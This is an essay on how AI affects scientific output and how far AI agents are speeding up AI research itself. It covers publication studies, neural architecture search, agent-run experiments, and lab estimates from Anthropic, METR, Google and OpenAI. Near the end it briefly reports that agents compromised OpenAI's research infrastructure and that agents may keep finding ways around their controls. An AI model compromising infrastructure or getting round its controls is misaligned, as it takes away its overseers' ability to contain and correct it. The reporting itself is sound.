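In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this kind of split between individuals and their fields. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 as AI-assisted. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

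To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They sampled batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest member. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. The AI papers clustered in areas with plentiful data, which is unsurprising because the methods need data.

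The gains for individuals are hard to interpret because ambitious scientists with large budgets may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a 2024 version of the study, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite in *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), AI users published 67% more papers, not three times as many.

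The 4.63% narrowing is the difference between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. They could be narrower than the rest without narrowing science as a whole, which would happen only if scientists who took up AI dropped topics that nobody else then pursued. The comparison does not measure whether they did.

Most of these papers used older kinds of machine learning to analyse data. The political scientist Henry Farrell expects language models to make the problem worse, because they are very good at reproducing an established type of paper (*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, Programmable Mutter). His example is the survey experiment in political science, a format that younger researchers copy because it gets past reviewers.

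In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI-written text in papers on three preprint servers, where researchers post work before journals review it. After authors seemed to start using language models, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on the servers for biology and the social sciences. The comparison follows the same people over time, so lasting differences between authors cannot explain the increase. However, some authors might have turned to a language model because they had several papers to finish.

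They also found that users of the models cited a more varied literature, which counts against Farrell's fear. But complex, polished prose, which had been a weak sign of a good paper, stopped being one when a model had helped write it. Reviewers therefore lost a quick indicator of quality while the number of papers they had to judge was rising.

### Computer science since 2017

AI research has grown faster than almost any other field. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly the most distinctive words were used in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every word is equally common and approaches 1 when a few words dominate. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's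 language models. By 2025 it had risen to 0.33. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same years.

Lu and colleagues also found that 54% of researchers' moves between the three broad subfields of AI, systems and theory ended in AI. That is only slightly above 50%, the highest share possible if as many people left AI as joined it, but AI gained more people than it lost in every year of the study.

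They then counted a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years. The number of new ideas surged after each of the field's breakthroughs and then fell, more steeply after the Transformer than after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Lu and colleagues conclude that a big breakthrough attracts so much attention that it depletes the variety of ideas the next one would need.

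The narrowing of vocabulary is well documented, but the conclusion goes well beyond that evidence. It relies on very few breakthroughs, and the data since language models became popular cover only about three years. Researchers may also have crowded into one approach because it was the most productive. Wu and colleagues list one study that found AI papers becoming more disruptive after 2014 and another that found AI patents becoming less disruptive.

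### Reviewers under strain

The same study has more direct evidence about reviewers. Across 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025, their stated confidence in their own judgment fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, at both AI and non-AI conferences. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences can no longer match papers to reviewers who know the subject.

Health research has a related problem. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study in which Spick and colleagues used trends from before 2023 to forecast the number of papers based on 36 large health datasets, then compared the forecast with the number researchers published. The results suggest a surge of formulaic papers, possibly written with AI.

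On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and arXiv's moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. The cap doesn't limit how many people submit, and the STOC conference's cap did not prevent a surge.

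Several AI conferences have tried a different remedy, requiring people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this policy and found that the most prolific authors came to dominate reviewing and favoured work like their own. The researchers chose the model's settings by hand and present it only as an illustration of what could go wrong.

### Production and progress

Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between rapidly rising output and flat or slowing progress the "production-progress paradox". They think AI will probably widen it. Universities reward papers because they are easy to count, so scientists will use AI to write more of them, and original work will be even harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

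They also worry about errors and poor understanding. Surveys of machine-learning research have found mistakes affecting more than 600 papers in 30 fields, such as testing a model on data used to train it. A model that predicts well can also lead scientists to keep a bad theory. For example, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' motions accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits.

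Progress per researcher has clearly fallen on several measures, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the trend in total progress is less clear, which weakens the argument. The extra papers may have been wasteful without slowing progress. The claim that they do active harm rests mainly on the attention mechanism, and the evidence for that mechanism is a correlation.

The economics writer Noah Smith takes the opposite view, that AI reverses the decline. Under the equation used by Bloom and colleagues, if research productivity keeps falling by about 5% a year, a country has to double its research effort every 14 years to keep growing at the same rate. That becomes very difficult when its population stops growing, but AI systems could supply the extra effort. A hundredfold increase in effort would offset roughly 90 years of decline.

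That calculation makes two generous assumptions. First, it treats an AI system as a complete researcher. If AI supplies only execution, human judgment would limit the gain, as in the weak-link models. Second, it assumes that research productivity would keep falling at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity in semiconductors fell so fast partly because research effort rose so fast and used up the easier ideas sooner. A sudden hundredfold increase in effort could then bring many discoveries forward and leave harder problems for later.

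AI might also relieve the shortage of attention, because it can read all 100,000 papers in a field and find the obscure but important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful, because search engines such as Google Scholar seem to have concentrated attention on papers that were already famous. An AI system that ranks papers by citations would have the same effect, but one that checks the results itself might not.

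The unit distance problem is a better counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than any citation statistic, because AI pursued an idea that experts had neglected and mathematicians could check the result. Their warning is harder to dismiss in fields without a quick and reliable check. They cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which had produced a tool that doctors could use.

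## Automated search inside machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can test an idea quickly by training a model and checking its score, so they were able to automate part of their own research years before coding agents existed. Their best-known tool was *neural architecture search*, software that designs neural networks, which was central to the AutoML boom described in Interconnects.

### How a program designs a network

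A program that designs neural networks automatically needs a search space, a search method and a way to estimate performance. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) presented the system that made the field popular. The system searched for a network that could sort the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories.

The search space is the set of designs the program may propose. Image networks consist of layers of filters, which are small grids of numbers that respond to visual patterns. For each layer, the program chose among four filter heights, four filter widths and four numbers of filters, giving 64 options. A 15-layer network had 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible designs, not counting the choice of which layers to connect.

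Zoph and Le used a second network, the controller, to write out each design as a string of choices. They trained each design on 45,000 photographs and tested it on 5,000 others. When a design scored well, they adjusted the controller to make similar choices more likely.

The system trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs) and tried 12,800 designs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives the running time as three to four weeks. The same work would take around 50 years on one chip.

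People supplied a good deal of the judgment in this work. The first designs from the search misclassified 5.5% of the test photographs. Zoph and Le then allowed for layers that shrink the image, at two positions they chose, and the error fell to 4.47%. They also added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. That was slightly better than the 3.74% of a comparable human design, though another human design had already reached 3.46%.

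Most of the computation went into training thousands of networks that were then discarded. Later systems reduced it with *weight sharing*, in which all the designs use one common set of trained numbers, so the program can score a new design without training it from scratch. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, put the compute time per design at 4 GPU-hours with full training and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing, a 300-fold drop. The compute needed for a whole search fell from 2,000 GPU-days or more to fewer than 10.

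### Choosing designs at random

Li and Talwalkar also tested how much the search methods contributed by replacing them with random choice while keeping the low-compute ways of estimating performance.

| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, as re-run by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
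| Random choice with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random choice, stopping poor designs early | 9 | 3.03% |

Random choice came within 0.07 percentage points of DARTS, then a leading method, in the same search space. Five more random runs did slightly worse, and the average over all six was 2.92%. The first two systems searched different spaces, so their rows are less comparable.

On a second benchmark, which tests next-word prediction, random choice did slightly better than DARTS in one run and slightly worse in another. A design from 1997, trained with newer techniques, easily beat the design that Zoph and Le's search had found for this task.

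The search space probably explains much of this. Experts had filled it with building blocks they already knew worked well, so even a random combination was likely to be decent. In a less carefully chosen space, random search does badly. When Google researchers looked for new training algorithms among more than two million random programs, the best one was much worse than the standard algorithm.

Some evidence also favours the clever methods over random search. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), reinforcement learning beat random search by more than one percentage point with the same computing budget. However, that comparison scored networks after only 20 passes through the data, and early scores can be a poor guide to performance after longer training, as Li and Talwalkar found with four DARTS designs.

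| Design | Error after 100 passes | Error after 600 passes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.51% (best) | 3.05% (worst) |
| B | 7.63% | 2.92% |
| C | 7.67% | 2.77% (best) |
| D | 8.38% (worst) | 3.00% |

Anyone who stopped after 100 passes would have picked the design that turned out worst. Four designs are too few to estimate a correlation, but the searches often used even shorter training.

### Improvements that disappeared on re-testing

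People who design networks by hand have similar trouble. By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, usually with experiments showing a benefit. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase and trained them under the same conditions, at a size of about 223 million parameters (the numbers a network learns).

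Most of the changes did not meaningfully help. Those that did were usually minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed, was one of the failures. It predicted text slightly worse than the original Transformer and ran about 12% slower.

Narang and colleagues suspect that many improvements depend on details of the software and tasks their inventors used. They ruled out some other explanations. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check their own versions of the techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that these were correct.

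A more serious objection is that the researchers used the same training settings for every variant, which might have handicapped some of them. They tried 25 configurations of one variant and none matched the original Transformer, but other variants might still have done better with different settings.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 mostly newer changes to the Transformer on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two gave a clear improvement after correction for the number of tests, and one of them made training collapse at 3 billion parameters.

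Each change that could be trained at both 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters either helped at both sizes or hurt at both. But among the seven that seemed to help, the rankings at the two sizes had a correlation of −0.27. The smaller models were therefore useful for rejecting bad ideas but not for picking the best of the promising ones, which an automated search has to do. The differences among the seven were small, so noise may explain much of the reordering.

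The usual score for a language model, its *loss*, was also misleading. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. One change raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on a set of language tasks by 16 percentage points.

### EfficientNet

Automated search also had successes. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) used it to design a small image network, then enlarged the network by a fixed rule. Each time they doubled the computation, they made the network about 20% deeper and 10% wider and gave it images with 15% more pixels per side. The largest version matched the accuracy of the best existing network on ImageNet, a standard image test, and was 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster.

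Part of this lead lasted only about two years. Bello, Fedus and colleagues, including Zoph, returned to a human design from 2015 in *Revisiting ResNets* (2021). Better training alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small, well-known changes brought it to 83.4%. The resulting networks, enlarged using better rules, were about as accurate as EfficientNets and 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's chips.

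Bello and colleagues also found that EfficientNet's rule for enlarging networks was not the best, even for EfficientNet. Tan and Le had worked out the rule on their small network because searching for it on large networks would have taken too much computation.

### A searched optimiser

An *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Most language models have used one called AdamW. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that started from AdamW's code. A program inserted, deleted and altered lines at random and kept the versions that trained small models best. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

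Chen and colleagues wanted optimisers for training tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger than these tests. They therefore tried the promising optimisers on tasks 10 times larger, and the survivors on tasks 100 times larger. These extra rounds mattered because the search often kept improving its scores on the small tasks while its optimisers got worse on larger ones.

Researchers simplified the winning optimiser by hand and named it Lion. It fits in a few lines of code. They reported that it cut the computing needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and some language models by up to a factor of two. On their largest language dataset, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the existing optimiser, but they did slightly better on other language tests.

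*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) later compared 11 carefully tuned optimisers on language models. Lion performed about the same as AdamW, though it was sometimes up to 5% slower and fell further behind as models grew. Lion still uses less memory, because it stores one extra number per parameter while AdamW stores two. Google also used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

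### Tuning the settings

More routine automation, such as tuning hyperparameters, may have saved more compute. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter language model, and the model trained up to twice as fast.

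That is as large as the gain claimed for many new optimisers, often from comparisons with this poorly tuned recipe. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast.

Good settings change as models grow, but the change can be predictable enough to choose settings for a large model from small experiments. Wen and colleagues found the best settings for 12 combinations of model size and data, fitted a formula for how they change with scale, and used it to choose AdamW's settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Those settings worked almost as well as those from a full search at that size.

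Such extrapolations can still be wrong. A similar formula predicted that Muon, a human-designed optimiser, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Yet Kimi K2, a far larger Chinese model, was trained with a version of Muon. This suggests that Muon keeps some advantage at larger sizes, though it is not a controlled comparison.

### AlphaEvolve's engineering gains

Some of Google's later gains avoided the problem of scale because engineers could test the change on the system they wanted to improve. For example, AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs and set the mathematical records described earlier, found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, the rule had been running for more than a year and freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

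The other is a faster *kernel*, a routine that carries out basic arithmetic on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup for an important kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, and this shortened training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Still, 1% of a very large training bill is a lot of money, and Google says optimizing kernels now takes days instead of weeks.

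Timing a kernel is a nearly perfect test of its speed, but the only comparable test of a new network design is to train the full-sized model.

### Agents that run their own experiments

The early systems could only choose from options that people had listed in advance. Coding agents can read the results so far, propose an explanation for them and rewrite any part of the training code, so the random-search results of 2019 are weak evidence of what agents can do. Judging large models by small ones is still a problem.

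The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the code for training a small language model (Fortune, March 2026). The agent ran 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Schmid adds in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that Karpathy had already tuned this code well. The improvements included adding a missing scaling factor and correcting several poor settings.

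The changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, together cutting its training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But both models were small, and Schmid notes that this was not a controlled study.

Teams of agents can search faster than a single agent. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams that worked on the same kind of problem using five-minute training runs. The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took a single agent 65. Starting from an already improved version, the teams found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The teams' average gain per experiment was about 12 times smaller in this second stage than in the first.

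In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), some findings reversed when the agent moved to a harder task. Dropping a technique that blends training pictures raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on a small image network, but using it raised accuracy by 0.77 points on a network nearly four times larger. The agent carried over its old settings and didn't check them until a person told it to. The second task also had 100 categories of picture instead of ten, so network size may not have caused the reversal.

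The most ambitious of these experiments is *Athanor* (2026). Four agents took a raw language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it to follow instructions and solve problems. After 104 hours and about $12,000, the model scored 67.3 on the tests used during development, against 66.5 for the version released by its own developer. On tests the agents did not know existed, it scored 48.2 against 47.9, so they had not merely learned to exploit the tests they could see. But the agents relied on public training data, much of which other people had produced with stronger models.

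The four agents handled the engineering and planning well, but they were all copies of the same model, and they settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) likewise mostly combined known techniques. They proposed nothing as new as the Transformer, though human researchers rarely do either. If every copy tends to generate the same ideas, running more copies may mostly produce more tests of those few ideas.

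## What AI laboratories measured once agents wrote most of the code

The use of agents has spread from research on small test models to the research that produces the most capable ones. In 2026, the companies doing that research published figures on how it had changed. These figures are the most direct test so far of whether cheap automated execution speeds up discovery.

Agents write most of the new code at Google and Anthropic. AI produced 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by the time The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, with people reviewing the results. Anthropic's share is slightly higher, at 80%. It is harder to tell how much this increases each researcher's output or speeds up improvements to the models.

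### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated how writing eight times as much code might affect a researcher's total output (Kwa 2026). If coding took half of a researcher's time before agents arrived, and agents help only with coding, then with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other work, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

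Other values of σ give nearly the same answer. If coding is a poor substitute for the rest of the job, researchers spend less time on it once it becomes fast. In that case, agents must have increased the code produced per hour of coding by much more than eight times for total output to rise eightfold.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
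| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The eightfold rise in code also rules out σ = 0, where coding and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. In that case, even instant coding would free only the half of a researcher's time spent coding, so the other work and the amount of code could only double. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would require an implausibly large speed-up in coding.

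These estimates assume that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is inflated by the trial's central estimate of 1.83 times, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for agents helping less with the most important code, and estimates a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain in total output. Researchers may also be writing code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have made a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree.

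When a laboratory's researchers get 2.5 times as much done, its research speeds up by less than that, because experiments still need chips. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a 2.5-fold gain in labour with the same compute speeds up research about 1.7 times, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain.

### How fast researchers feel

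The same 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with AI, and the models have improved a lot since then. The trial is weak evidence about today's agents, but it still shows that self-reports can be wrong.

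METR could not repeat the trial with newer tools because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. It turned to surveys instead, in which a wide range of engineers and researchers reported being about twice as productive. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work. Someone who finishes ten unimportant jobs in an afternoon may be working much faster without producing much more value.

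Anthropic staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, around the time they were getting access to a model called Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that well-informed employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the gain closer to 1.5 times. A reply to that essay quotes an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 people, whose estimates of their gain ranged from 30% to 700% and averaged 152%, or about 2.5 times their old output.

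METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used a survey of this kind in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were badly framed and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The estimates for spring 2026 are 1.5, 2.5 and 4 for roughly the same quantity, and no experiment has shown which is most accurate.

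### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models themselves improve avoids this problem. The fullest attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

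The laboratories' main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
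| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

Unreleased models affect this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise not sped up.

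METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. For example, METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either.

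The published evidence has other weaknesses. Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on a growing number of the tests, which makes further progress hard to measure. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment. One member of its team discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer, which they declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

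I find the doubling believable but far from established. Ordinary choices about how to analyse the data produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards the same number. In April it put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a doubling. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document.

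The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, if AI plausibly caused it, as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold.

### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

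By autumn, Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that these reports are consistent with only a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. If each source provides half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress from better methods must become three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If better methods provide two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

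Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips for experiments has not accelerated, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough total is a tenfold gain, close to what the staff report.

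The agreement is only modest evidence, because other reasonable assumptions give very different totals. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 3.5-fold gain in labour is enough to double the pace of research, and a 12-fold gain would make research nearly four times as fast. The formula would also fit if employees had overestimated their own speed by a factor of three. Both calculations still imply that researchers' work has sped up much more than the company's progress, as the weak-link models predict.

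### Google's different answer

Google reached a different conclusion in the same month. The two main findings on AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) are that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

AI writes at least three-quarters of the new code at both Google and Anthropic, so the share of code it writes is evidently a poor guide to the speed of research. Google may have sped up less than Anthropic. METR's lower estimate for all developers is consistent with that, although the estimate has other possible explanations.

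The two companies' measurements may also not be comparable. Capability indexes use arbitrary units, so a ten-point gain on one company's index may be larger or smaller than a ten-point gain on the other's. Dividing each company's recent growth by its earlier growth solves this only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, and the result also depends on how fast the company was improving before. A fair comparison would give both companies' models, including the unreleased ones, the same tests and use the same dates. METR's all-developer estimate is a step towards that, but outsiders rarely have access to unreleased models.

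People can also disagree about what counts as "significant". A company that sped up by 20% or 30% could reasonably call that insignificant, especially when the uncertainty is as large as METR found at Anthropic.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete different kinds of research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by task length.

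| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work affects agents' success even more than its length does. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Both are execution, so agents still lack some execution skills as well as judgment.

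These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, so they understate the agents' improvement if researchers assign harder work as the agents get better. In its earlier study, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded and left out unclear cases, which could bias the results in either direction. In that study, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

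OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used as much as $23,000 worth a day. But heavy use is weak evidence of faster progress, since researchers don't pay for it themselves.

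### Where the next limit may be

Agents have already relieved one bottleneck at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen, that one team had stopped holding office hours, and that posts to a main internal help channel had also fallen.

The company expects researchers to spend more of their time on whatever agents do worst, and expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease. An episode in August suggests that compute was already scarce. OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost immediately. Researchers evidently had other experiments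 they wanted to run, but nobody has reported how valuable those were.

The restrictions themselves limited research. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. If agents keep finding ways around their controls, safety checks could take a growing share of a project's time.

BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* draws a related conclusion from Anthropic's figures, which show that Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering tasks has reached 76%. BestHub expects setting goals, validating results and keeping control of the agents to become the scarce work. None of the three companies has published how much time its people spend reviewing agents' work, so it is hard to tell whether review already slows them down.

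Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projects that Claude will not lead the company's research until mid-2027.

METR's latest tests of public models show a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models complete half of tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, if the answers are easy to check. The length of task that models can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable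 Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, but METR could publish that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, and that Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

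## Whether AI research is more like mathematics or drug discovery

Forecasts for AI research depend a good deal on whether it is more like drug discovery or mathematics. Drug companies greatly sped up the early steps of their research but got few extra drugs. Automated theorem proving improved slowly for decades, then solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics within about two years. Someone who accepts METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled can still expect little further acceleration if they think AI research is more like drug discovery.

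### Patel's case for mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. Mathematics did much to change his mind. His argument has four steps:

1. AI improves fastest where a machine can check the answer and the model can practise thousands of times. In programming contests and well-defined mathematics, models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.
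2. AI research has checks of this kind, above all a model's loss on text held back from its training.
3. Progress in AI comes largely from persistent trial and from combining ideas from neighbouring fields, which models already do well.
4. AI research will therefore go the way of mathematics.

For the third step, Patel cites an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and saw that it could carry information across long passages and let chips work in parallel. The example relies on hindsight, because the same researchers also knew about many ideas that led nowhere. Cheap experiments make that less of a problem, since an agent can try all the combinations, provided the right one would have stood out in a small test.

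Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs that ability even less. Mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly for the theory they might lead to, whereas an AI laboratory gains from any recipe that makes training cheaper, even if nobody knows why it works. Testing the equivalent of random conjectures would therefore be far more useful in AI than in mathematics.

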